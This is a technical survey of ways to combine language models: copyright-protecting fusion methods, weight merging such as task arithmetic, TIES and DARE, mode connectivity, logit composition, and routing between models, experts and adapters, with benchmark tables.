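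To build such a model, a developer splits the training data in two so that no protected work is in both halves, then trains one model on each half. At least one model is therefore trained without any given protected work. The developer then combines the models' distributions over whole texts with the minimum rule or an equal-weight product. If each model outputs its own memorised text half the time and otherwise samples from a shared distribution, the minimum rule gives both memorised texts a probability of zero. Rescaling then doubles the probability of every other text, so b is 1. Consensus sampling with s = 1 draws its answers from this rescaled distribution.

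Splitting the data is hard because a well-known text may be quoted in many documents. If a work can appear in up to m documents, the developer needs m + 1 models to be sure that at least one was not trained on it.

Little overlap between the models is dangerous here as well. Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) constructs a case in which a model reproduces a stored work whenever the prompt describes the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. One of the two models puts all its probability on that work, and the other gives it only a tiny probability. The work is the only text that both could produce, so rescaling the minimum of their probabilities makes the copy certain. Consensus sampling would almost always abstain in this case. Cohen also proves that a user who sends enough prompts can sometimes recover the entire training set, however small b is for each response. Both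 are worst cases constructed for the proofs, and Cohen accepts that the definition may still give useful protection in many natural settings.

### CP-Fuse

Combining distributions over whole texts takes too much computation for long outputs, so Vyas and colleagues suggested multiplying the models' next-token distributions at each step, which can give a very different result. Suppose one model has memorised a passage and assigns probability 0.99 to its next token and 0.01 to an alternative, while the other model assigns them 0.3 and 0.7. The equal-weight product gives the memorised token a probability of 0.87. This can happen at every token, so the system may recite the whole passage even though the second model would almost never have written it.

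Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, solve this by letting the weights depend on the text so far. At each step their method, CP-Fuse, picks the next-token distribution p that minimises the larger of two numbers, one for each model i:

$$D(p \,\|\, p_i) - \log P_i(\text{text so far})$$

A model that gave the text so far a low probability has a large second term, so p has to stay close to that model. The solution is always a weighted product. Abad and colleagues prove that it either makes the expected log-probability of the text, including the new token, equal under both models, or uses only the model that gave the text a lower probability. In the example, if the memorising model gives the text so far 50 times the probability that the other model does, CP-Fuse uses the other model alone, and the memorised token's probability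 falls from 0.87 to 0.3.

To test this, Abad and colleagues split each of several datasets into two sets of 3,000 texts and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each set for 50 passes, so that the models memorised nearly everything. They then prompted the systems with the openings of training examples. The table gives the average length, in characters, of word-for-word copying from the first set among the 5% of outputs that copied most. MemFree is a filter that blocks any run of ten tokens from the training data.

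| System | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on these texts | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| Model trained on the other set | 43 | 42 | 26 |
| MemFree | 165 | 111 | 64 |
| Equal-weight product, token by token | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |

CP-Fuse made the copied passages 21 to 48 times shorter, close to the length seen with a model that had never seen the texts. The combination solved 47% of the problems in APPS, a programming test, compared with 43% and 42% for the separate models, and its stories scored the same for fluency. Prompting it with longer openings from the original stories hardly increased the copying.

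Looser resemblance is harder to rule out. The plagiarism detector JPlag scored the code at 0.03, where 1 means a copy, but another detector, Dolos, scored it at 0.70, compared with 0.40 for code from the model trained on the other set. The guarantee also does not hold for text that both models have memorised.

### Staying close to one trusted model

A developer who has a model trained only on openly licensed text doesn't need to split the data. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model as an anchor for a stronger one that may have memorised protected books. At each token, the program takes the distribution closest to the strong model's among those within an allowed KL divergence of the anchor's, and this too is a weighted product. Tokens on which the models agree use up little of the allowance, and the program saves the rest for later tokens. The program starts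 with a smaller allowance if the prompt itself looks memorised, because copying tends to begin early in a response.

By the chain rule, these allowances add up to a limit on the divergence for the whole text. The limit applies to an average, so it is weaker than the strictest bound of Vyas and colleagues. With natural logarithms, a total allowance of 20 would in principle let the system write the same passage every time, if the anchor gives that passage a probability of at least two in a billion.

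He and colleagues tested real copying from 16 novels still under copyright, with Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model and their own 1.8-billion-parameter TinyComma as the anchor. They compared settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two models. They measured factual accuracy as the share of claims in generated biographies that a search supported, and scored fluency out of 5.

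| System | Factual accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| Anchored decoding | 0.53 | 4.0 |

The comparison puts CP-Fuse at a disadvantage, because it is designed for two equally capable models and here had to balance a strong one against a weak one. Anchored decoding ran only 1.1 times slower than Llama alone because the anchor is small. But it requires knowing which model to trust, which the ticket office with three suppliers doesn't know.

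## Merging weights, and when it matches mixing outputs

Weight merging combines the models' parameters once, before use, so the merged model costs no more to run than one of the originals. Its simplest form, weight averaging, is also called a model soup, and rewarded soups are a weighted version. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, add up changes instead. Fine-tuning moves a model's parameters from θ<sub>base</sub> to θ<sub>i</sub>, and the difference τ<sub>i</sub> = θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>base</sub> is called a task vector. The merged model is

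$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i$$

The scale λ works like a steering strength, and developers usually choose it by trying several values on validation data. With n models and λ = 1/n, the base weights cancel and the formula gives the plain average of the models' weights.

Adding task vectors, like averaging weights, requires models with the same architecture and, in practice, nearly always the same starting model. Proxy-tuning can add the difference in logits between a tuned and an untuned 7B model to the logits of a 70B model, but a 7B task vector can't be added to the 70B model's weights because the two have different numbers of parameters.

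Subtracting a task vector can reduce a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. With a prompt chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9, partly because they chose the largest scaling factor λ that kept the rise within 0.5. Adding task vectors worked well for image classifiers. Merging two specialists kept 98.9% of their accuracy on average, and merging all eight kept 91.2%.

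### Reducing interference with TIES and DARE

In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) trace the lost skill to two kinds of interference. Many parameters change during fine-tuning without affecting the results, and averaging such an idle change with another model's important one shrinks the important one. Models can also push the same parameter in opposite directions, so that their changes cancel. TIES deals with both problems in three steps:

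1. **Trim.** It keeps the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and resets the rest to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each parameter, it adds up the positive and the negative changes separately and picks the sign with the larger total.
3. **Merge.** It averages only the remaining changes that have the elected sign, then scales the result by λ and adds it to the base model.

The table shows invented changes to four parameters in the ticket office's two models. In this example, TIES keeps the larger half of each model's changes and uses λ = 1.

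| Parameter | Politeness model | Mathematics model | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.04 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

TIES restores the important changes to parameters 1 and 3. On parameter 2, however, it applies the politeness model's full change, which is the opposite of what the mathematics model learned.

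With the text model T5-Large, plain averaging scored 59.6% over a set of tasks, task arithmetic 73.3% and TIES 76.9%. The separate specialist models averaged 88.8%, about 12 points higher than the best merge.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced DARE, which instead deletes each change at random with probability p and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, a change of 0.02 has a one-in-ten chance of becoming 0.2 and otherwise becomes 0, so its average is still 0.02. A layer adds up the effects of many parameters, so much of the randomness averages out. With 90% of the changes deleted, the internal representations of tokens still had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the originals (1 means the same direction).

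Two models thinned out this way both change the same parameter only 1% of the time, so direct clashes are rare. But each merged parameter has the same expected value as under task arithmetic, so DARE reduces clashes but adds noise.

### Adding weights is different from adding outputs

With λ = 1, task arithmetic looks just like the steering formula with the base model as every expert's anti-expert:

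$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

$$z_{\text{mixed}} = z_{\text{base}} + \sum_i (z_i - z_{\text{base}})$$

The first formula applies to billions of parameters before there is any prompt, while the second applies to one score per vocabulary token and must be recalculated at every step.

Suppose a model has a single parameter w and computes f(x) = w²x. Two models with w = 1 and w = 3 output x and 9x, which average to 5x. Averaging their parameters gives w = 2, which outputs 4x. If the function were f(x) = wx, both procedures would give 2x. When a model's output is linear in its parameters, averaging the parameters gives the same result as averaging the outputs.

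They also nearly agree when the parameters are close together. With w = 1 and w = 1.1, the average output is 1.105x and the merged model's output is 1.1025x. The distance between the parameters is 20 times smaller than before, and the gap between the outputs is 400 times smaller. Most smooth functions are almost linear over short distances, and fine-tuning usually moves a model's parameters only a short distance from their pretrained values.

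If a language model is close enough to linear in this sense, weight averaging approximately averages the logits, so it resembles the product rule more than an average of probabilities. Ilharco and colleagues compared weight averaging with logit averaging on pairs of image classifiers and found a correlation of 0.99 between the accuracies of the two methods. Averaging the logits was slightly more accurate overall. Despite their similar accuracies, the two methods may still have given different answers for some images.

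### Why the models need a common start

Networks with very different parameters can compute the same function. For f(x) = abx, the settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = −2, b = −3 both give 6x, but their average gives 0. Shi and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect by flipping the signs of attention matrices. Networks trained from separate random starts differ in many such ways, such as having equivalent neurons in a different order, so averaging their weights can produce a network that performs much worse than either.

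The loss barrier measures this damage. Let θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> be two models' parameters, let θ<sub>λ</sub> be a point on the straight line between them, and let L be the loss on some task. The barrier, as defined in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), is

$$\max_\lambda L(\theta_\lambda) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\bigr)$$

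Two models are mode-connected if a path of low loss joins them, and linearly mode-connected if that path is a straight line. Averages of their weights lie on the straight line between them, so a curved path of low loss doesn't ensure that the averages have low loss. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear mode connectivity typically requires that the models share the early part of their training or that one model's neurons be reordered to match the other's.

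The shared part of training can be short. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) split one training run into two copies after various numbers of passes through the data. Later splits gave lower loss on the line between the finished copies' weights, and the loss was already low for splits made long before the end of training. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained model share far more of their training than that. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) relies on this property to blend the weights of an ordinary instruction-following model with those of one trained to reason at length.

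The definition of mode connectivity assumes that both models do about equally well on the same task, as Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*. The ticket office's politeness model is bad at arithmetic, so one end of the line between the two specialists already has a high arithmetic loss. Mode connectivity can therefore explain why averaging several mathematics models works, but not why merging the two specialists would keep both skills.

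Zhou and colleagues propose a different explanation. They looked at features, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, in image and text models fine-tuned from a common start. At every layer ℓ they tested, the features of the merged model were close to the average of the separate models' features:

$$f^{(\ell)}\bigl(\alpha\theta_i + (1-\alpha)\theta_j\bigr) \approx \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_i) + (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(\theta_j)$$

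At the last layer, this means that averaging weights is close to averaging logits. In the reported tests on small image networks, the match improved with longer pretraining and hardly depended on how similar the two fine-tuning tasks were.

The evidence for large language models is weaker. *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs* (2025) found that the outputs of a complete Llama-2-7B did not change linearly enough with its weights for the paper's merging method to work. The method did work when applied separately to smaller parts of the network.

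A developer can also make merging weights match mixing outputs by fine-tuning a linear approximation of the network around its starting parameters. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that for image models this improved the addition of task vectors by up to 5 percentage points and subtraction by up to 13. However, models fine-tuned this way are less skilled before merging. On the six tasks in *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026), they lost several points of accuracy on their own task.

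### When adding logits gives exactly the right mixture

Even a merge that reproduces added logits is only as good as the mixture those logits give. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, state a condition under which the mixture is exactly right. As probabilities, the logit formula is

$$\hat p(v) \propto p_{\text{base}}(v) \prod_i \frac{p_i(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

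The condition is that each expert's distribution differs from the base model's only at certain positions in the text, and that no two experts differ from it at the same position. At all other positions, the expert's distribution equals the base model's, so the ratio of the two is 1 and drops out.

Suppose the ticket office tuned both its models from the same base model. At the refund amount, the base model and the politeness model both give "51" a probability of 0.2, and the mathematics model gives it 0.9. The formula gives 0.2 × (0.9/0.2) × (0.2/0.2) = 0.9, exactly the mathematics model's probability. At the greeting, the mathematics model's ratio is 1, so the formula gives the politeness model's probability, and no one has to specify which model should write which token.

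The positions don't have to be fixed in advance. In Kumar and colleagues' example, one expert has learned the identity sin²x + cos²x = 1, another has learned sec²x − tan²x = 1, and the base model generates the algebra in between. The result still holds if the proof so far determines which expert, if any, differs from the base at the next step. The probabilities already sum to one at every step, so the normalising constant Z is always 1 and the token-level and text-level products are the same.

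If the experts overlap, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose only two amounts are possible and politeness training had lowered the probability of "51" from 0.2 to 0.1. The mixture would then give "51" a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9.

Two writing styles may both affect every token, in which case they can't be separated by position. Kumar and colleagues offer another theorem for skills that separate only after an invertible transformation of the text into other features. But its proof treats the token-level product as equal to the text-level one, which requires the product of the constants Z to be the same for every text. The theorem's weaker condition doesn't ensure this, so the argument supports only the text-level product, which is much harder to sample from.

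A similar condition applies in weight space. Task arithmetic works without interference if each task vector changes the network's output only on inputs from its own task. A language model's input at each step is the prefix, so both conditions require that at most one expert changes the output after a given prefix. Kumar and colleagues note that the two formulas give identical outputs for networks that are linear in their parameters. For other networks the link is an analogy, because separation between the experts' outputs doesn't guarantee that their weight changes can be added without interference.

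They first checked the rule on three tiny models. One copied its input, one replaced every A with K, and one replaced every M with B. The mixture made both replacements correctly in every string they tested. They then combined the pretrained Gemma 2 2B with two fine-tuned versions of it, one for coding and one for mathematics. The table gives scores as percentages. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test programming.

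| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7 | 33.9 | 3.2 | 16.3 |
| Coding expert | 24.4 | 38.1 | 3.2 | 16.7 |
| Mathematics expert | 13.4 | 32.8 | 50.2 | 25.5 |
| Mixture | 30.5 | 39.4 | 41.2 | 24.2 |

The mixture beat the coding expert at coding and kept most of the mathematics expert's skill. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the mixture's lead on that benchmark is 10 problems.

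These results also suggest that the condition doesn't hold for real models. The mathematics expert scored 13.4% on HumanEval+, well above the base model's 3.7%, so it departs from the base on code too. If it had matched the base on code, the mixture would have scored 24.4%, the same as the coding expert. The overlap seems to have helped on HumanEval+, but it hurt on GSM8K, where the mixture lost 9 points. The coding expert scored exactly the same as the base on GSM8K, but two models with equal scores can still have different distributions.

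With more than two experts, performance collapsed. The mixture often finished a program and then continued with gibberish. Kumar and colleagues think this probably happened because the experts differed in when they produced the end-of-text token. Each added expert makes this problem worse because the formula divides by the base model's probability one more time. Suppose the odds in favour of stopping are 4 to 1 under the base model and 2 to 1 under every expert. With two experts, the combined odds in favour of stopping are 2 × 2 / 4, or even. With three, they are 2 × 2 × 2 / 4², or 1 to 2, so the mixture is more likely to continue even though every model gives stopping the higher probability.

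The paper tests one base model and, as it acknowledges, lacks strong merging baselines. It therefore doesn't show whether merging the same two experts' weights would have worked as well with a third of the compute at inference.

### Merging at larger scale

The two Gemma experts come from *MergeBench*, a benchmark for weight merging. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five specialists from each of eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, one each for instruction following, mathematics, languages, coding and safety. They then merged each set of five. The table shows the average percentage of the specialists' performance that the merged model kept. Localize-and-Stitch, which some of the same researchers devised, trains a mask to find the parameters that matter for each task and transfers only those.

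| Starting model | Weight averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE | Localize-and-Stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.4 | 70.3 | 61.7 | 66.1 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.0 | 72.9 | 63.0 | 69.4 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 78.7 | 91.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.4 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 89.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 89.9 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 90.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 94.4 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
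| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 88.6 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 88.8 | 95.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 98.3 | 104.6 | 101.1 | 91.8 | 100.1 |
| All eight | 83.1 | 87.2 | 84.8 | 83.1 | 89.7 |

TIES and DARE were meant to improve on task arithmetic, but TIES beat it on only three of the eight models and DARE on one. Both also took the longest to tune, with 30 combinations of settings to try, compared with 10 for task arithmetic. Plain averaging has no settings to tune, and He and colleagues recommend trying it first.

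Larger pretrained models merged better than smaller ones. He and colleagues write that merging consistently kept over 90% at 8 and 9 billion parameters, but on Llama-3.1-8B only Localize-and-Stitch and a version of it that needs no training data did so. Instruction-tuned models also merged better, which He and colleagues attribute to longer shared training. It may also be because an instruction-tuned model can already do much of what the specialists learn, so a poor merge loses less.

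Merging can fail even when the models share an ancestor. He et al. cite an earlier finding that merging CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat badly hurt performance, although both descend from Llama 2.

Training one model on all five kinds of data generally gave better results on the five skills than merging, and it costs about as much as training five specialists. Merged models kept more of the base model's knowledge of other subjects, probably because small λ and sparse changes keep them close to the base model. Merging also lets separate teams train their specialists in different ways. Cohere built its Command A model by merging specialists, while Llama 3's developers averaged models trained with different settings.

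Yadav and colleagues found that sign conflicts become more common with every added model. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless found that task arithmetic's gains over the base model grew steadily as more models were added, while TIES stayed close to the base model's performance. The study merged up to 12 independently fine-tuned versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The two papers' findings are compatible because a merged model can improve on its base while falling further behind each specialist at that specialist's own task.

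The choice of averaging method may matter more when merging many models. *Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher–Rao Manifold* (2026) merged between 2 and 11 versions of Qwen2.5-14B. Its method, which averages along a curved surface instead of a straight line, stayed stable across that range and performed best overall. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merging can distort a model's confidence even when its accuracy is unchanged, so accuracy is an incomplete test for anyone who wants to use the merged model's probabilities. The distortion would also affect any later mixture of its outputs with another model's.

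## Routing, and the three approaches measured side by side

A merged model keeps the same balance between its parents for every request, while routing lets the balance depend on the input. Researchers use "routing" for three procedures: sending a whole request to one model, activating some of the sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts layer, and choosing how strongly to apply each of several small add-ons to a model's weights. Results for one procedure often don't carry over to the others.

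### Sending a whole request to one model

In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers to choose between GPT-4, which then cost about $24.70 per million tokens, and Mixtral 8x7B, which cost about $0.24. The router uses only the request to estimate the probability that GPT-4 would give the better answer. It sends the request to GPT-4 if that probability is at or above a threshold α, and otherwise to Mixtral. For example, a request with a probability of 0.4 goes to GPT-4 at α = 0.3 and to Mixtral at α = 0.5. An operator can therefore trade quality against cost by changing α.

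The training data came mostly from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers from two anonymous models. Few of the votes compare any given pair of models, so Ong and colleagues sorted the models into ten tiers. They treated every vote between a model in the top two tiers and one in the third as a vote between a strong and a weak model. They also had GPT-4 judge about 120,000 more comparisons, which cost around $700.

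With this extra data, the best router recovered half the quality gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 on MT Bench while sending 13% of requests to GPT-4. A random router had to send 49%. The reported 3.66-fold saving is the ratio of these two figures, so it is relative to random routing rather than to using GPT-4 for every request. The routers also worked without retraining when choosing between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the most expensive router added at most 0.4% to the cost of generating answers with GPT-4.

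The routers depended heavily on training on similar questions. When trained on Arena votes alone, none beat random choice on GSM8K, and the best was only slightly better than random on MMLU. Closing half the quality gap on MMLU then required sending 45% of requests to GPT-4. Adding about 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, cut that share to 35%.

Microsoft offers a router of this kind, *model-router*, in Foundry, its platform for hosted models. It can choose from more than 40 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3. The router uses the text of the request, earlier messages and any tool descriptions to predict which model will do best. Microsoft trained it on hundreds of thousands of examples.

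An operator can choose among three modes. As Microsoft describes them, Balanced mode picks the cheapest model whose predicted quality is within about 1% to 2% of the best model's for that prompt. Cost mode widens that margin to about 5% to 6%, and Quality mode ignores cost. Suppose three models have predicted scores of 90, 89 and 86, and the better ones cost more. Quality mode picks the model that scores 90, Balanced mode the one that scores 89, and Cost mode the one that scores 86. The mode applies to a whole deployment, and changing it can take up to five minutes, so an operator who wants different modes for different requests needs several deployments.

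Operators can also restrict the router to a chosen subset of models. Otherwise, Microsoft can change the pool at any time. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) describes an update that added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and removed four retired models. Applications on default settings received the new pool automatically, so their answers could change even if their developers changed nothing. Each response includes the name of the model that generated it. Microsoft's announcement included no figures for the router's accuracy or delay.

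ChatGPT has also used routing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model and kept learning from signals such as users switching models manually. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, OpenAI later stopped automatically sending harder questions from free users and ChatGPT Go subscribers to the reasoning model. Sood's *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (2026) reports that OpenAI was introducing automatic model choice for its Dots agents, which can use several models on one job.

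A router can also choose a model for safety reasons. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. If they flag a request, such as one for help with offensive hacking, a less capable Opus model usually answers instead. The classifiers can also interrupt a response that Fable has already begun. Users can turn off switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Anthropic's API customers have to set up switching themselves.

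### How far routers fall short of the best choice

A router has to predict which model will succeed before any of them runs. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that the leading ones did almost equally well. The best averaged 77.01%, and a simple method that picks the model that did best on similar training questions averaged 76.95%.

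Lu and colleagues also compared the routers with an oracle, which solves a question whenever any model in the pool does. The best routers scored between 10.6 and 29.4 percentage points below it. Lucky guesses help the oracle, because it needs only one model to be right, but about 93% of the gap remained on one benchmark when they judged each model by the majority of ten attempts.

Most of the gap comes from questions that few models can solve. In a pool of nine models, questions that at most three solved made up 14% of the benchmark but 65% of the gap. Routers mainly learn which models are strong in general, which doesn't help when a usually weaker model is the only one with the right answer. Training on about ten times as many questions, with larger text encoders and more fine-tuning, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need to see the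 beginning of a model's answer.

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) also found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports that the best routers score a few points above the best single model and about twenty points below the oracle. Routing can still save money, as RouteLLM did, even if its answers are not much more accurate than the best single model's.

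### Gates inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture-of-experts layer chooses sub-networks for every token, and each such layer makes its own choice. The layer receives a list of numbers x that represents the current token in its context. A gate computes one score for each sub-network M<sub>i</sub> and keeps the k highest. Softmax turns these scores into weights g<sub>i</sub>(x), and the layer outputs

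$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i(x)\, M_i(x)$$

The output y goes to the next layer as a list of features (hidden activations). The network computes logits only once, after the last layer, so a sub-network produces no next-token distribution of its own.

Mixing activations can give a different result from mixing the predictions of separate models. Suppose one sub-network outputs (4, 0) and another outputs (0, 4), and the rest of the network gives "51" a logit equal to the product of the two numbers. Either sub-network alone gives a logit of 0, so averaging the two logits also gives 0. Mixing the activations equally gives (2, 2), which raises the logit to 4 and makes "51" more likely than it would be with either sub-network alone.

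Developers usually train the gate and the sub-networks together to predict the next token. Nobody assigns a subject to each sub-network, so an operator has no obvious way to get more mathematics or less slang. Removing a sub-network from an ordinary model of this kind may also damage the model, because the other parts learned to work with that sub-network.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that several organisations can contribute to without sharing their data, and whose sub-networks an operator can remove. Each organisation starts from the same public model and adds a second sub-network to each mixture layer. It then trains the new sub-networks and their part of the gate while keeping the public model frozen. Because every new sub-network is trained to work alongside the same frozen model, the organisations can later combine them all in one network without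 further training.

The gate is a matrix with one row per sub-network, and each sub-network's score is the product of its row with x. Adding or removing a contributor means adding or deleting its sub-networks and their rows. During training, the gate scored each contributor's sub-networks only against the public one, never against another contributor's. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a small amount from each contributor's score, so that the gate relies on the public sub-network unless another has a clear advantage.

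FlexOlmo tested this with public web text and seven specialised datasets, such as news, code and Reddit posts. Across 31 tasks, the combined model scored 41% higher than the public model in relative terms. Much of that gain may come from the additional data, so a better comparison is with earlier ways of combining models trained on the same datasets, including averaging their weights or their outputs. FlexOlmo beat these methods by an average of 10.1%. The largest version has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token.

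### Choosing adapter weights for each input

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights, called an adapter. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds to it the product AB of two much thinner matrices. If W is 2,000 by 2,000 and the inner dimension of AB, or rank, is 4, then A and B together have 16,000 numbers, compared with 4 million in W. Because W stays frozen, many adapters can share one copy of the model.

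Adapter routing merges these additions anew for each input. Given N adapters and a layer input x, it computes

$$A^*(x) = \sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i(x)\,A_i, \qquad B^*(x) = \sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i(x)\,B_i$$

and adds A\*B\* to the frozen weights. The coefficients λ<sub>i</sub> sum to one and can change at every token and in every layer. If they are the same for all inputs, this is ordinary merging. If one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0, it selects a single adapter.

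Averaging A and B separately gives a different result from averaging the adapters' changes to the weights. With two adapters at equal weight, the product is ¼(A<sub>1</sub>B<sub>1</sub> + A<sub>1</sub>B<sub>2</sub> + A<sub>2</sub>B<sub>1</sub> + A<sub>2</sub>B<sub>2</sub>), and the middle two terms each combine a matrix from one adapter with a matrix from the other. Lotfi and colleagues nevertheless found that merging the full products was only slightly better, and they averaged A and B separately because it takes fewer resources.

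The coefficients can come from a trained gate or from the adapters themselves. Arrow uses each adapter's matrices to calculate the input direction to which that adapter responds most strongly, then gives more weight to adapters whose directions line up more closely with the layer's current input. An operator can add or remove an adapter under Arrow without retraining. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes PHATGOOSE, which trains a small gate for each adapter while keeping the adapter frozen.

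### Averaging, merging and adapter routing on 256 tasks

Lotfi and colleagues also compared averaging with merging and adapter routing, mostly using the same ten specialised versions of Phi-2. Each version is the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a rank-4 adapter from a public library. The library's creators trained one adapter on each of 256 tasks from the Flan collection. They then sorted the tasks into ten groups whose adapters had similar weights, and trained a new adapter on each group.

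The systems were not given the task each input came from. The learned methods set their coefficients by minimising the loss on training examples from all the tasks. Most of the test losses appear only as bars in a chart, so the table below ranks the systems from lowest average loss to highest.

| Rank | Method | Coefficients | Model runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adapter for the correct group, with the task known | One adapter only | 1 |
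| 2 | Learned adapter routing | Learned, change with the input | 1 |
| 3 | Learned average of token probabilities | Learned, fixed | 10 |
| 4 | One adapter trained to imitate the learned average | None | 1 |
| 5 | Equal average of token probabilities | Equal | 10 |
| 6 | Learned merge | Learned, fixed | 1 |
| 7 | Equal merge | Equal | 1 |
| 8 | One adapter trained on all 256 tasks | None | 1 |

Output averaging did better than weight merging, learned routing did better than both, and knowing the task gave the best results. The routing here merged adapters inside one model based on the input, so the result doesn't show that sending each request to a single model would beat averaging.

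Learned routing also has an advantage in this comparison because it has many more trainable coefficients than the fixed mixtures. Each adapted layer needs its own gate, and with many adapters the gates can have more parameters than the adapters. Arrow, which needs no training, had a higher loss than an equal average of probabilities. Its loss was also sensitive to the number of adapters used, differing by 0.303 between the top four adapters and the top one alone, compared with 0.013 for learned routing.

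Lotfi and colleagues also examined why merging did worse. When they measured the loss on both tasks together, pairs of adapters were linearly mode-connected, but choosing the right adapter for each input still gave a lower loss than any point on the line between the two. A merged model can therefore avoid a sharp rise in loss and still lack much of what each specialist learned.

The last row is surprising because He and colleagues found that training one model on all the data generally beat merging. A rank-4 adapter may be too small to learn 256 tasks, while He and colleagues' models had to learn only five kinds of skill.

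More adapters did not always help. Of the 256 original adapters, 58 were not the best on the task they had learned. When the task was known, choosing from 150 of the adapters gave as low a loss as choosing from all 256. Replacing the 256 adapters with the ten group adapters lowered the loss for equal averaging and equal merging, but Arrow did better with the original library, perhaps because it could use only a few close matches.

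### A learned weight for every model at every token

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DLLG*, keep the models separate and learn how much each should count at each step. At step t, the combined logits are

$$z_t(v) = \sum_i w_{t,i}\, z_{t,i}(v)$$

This is the product rule with weights that change from token to token. Suppose the ticket office uses it after "We will refund £", where the mathematics model gives "51" 45 times the probability of "50", and the politeness model gives "50" 1.5 times the probability of "51". With weights of 0.9 for mathematics and 0.3 for politeness, "51" is 27 times as likely as "50". With the weights swapped, it is only about twice as likely.

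The gate that sets the weights is a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with a LoRA adapter. It receives the last hidden activations of all the models, compressed into a shorter list, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each model. The weights don't have to sum to one.

Li and colleagues trained the gate on about 24,000 mathematics and programming problems in three steps:

1. Each model writes its own answer to the problem, and an automatic checker marks the whole answer right (s<sub>i</sub> = 1) or wrong (s<sub>i</sub> = 0).
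2. All the models then read a correct reference answer, and the gate predicts a weight for each model at every token of it.
3. Training reduces the average of (w<sub>t,i</sub> − s<sub>i</sub>)² over all the tokens. It updates the gate and leaves the models frozen.

A model's label is the same at every token, so the training data doesn't identify which model should write a particular token. With a squared error, the best prediction is the probability that the model's own full answer is correct, given the text so far. That probability can change as the text grows, so the weights can still vary within an answer. In Li and colleagues' examples, the mathematics model had the highest weight while the answer worked through the problem, and the coding model had the highest weight as the answer turned into a program. The gate has probably learned that code usually appears in answers to problems the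 coding model can solve.

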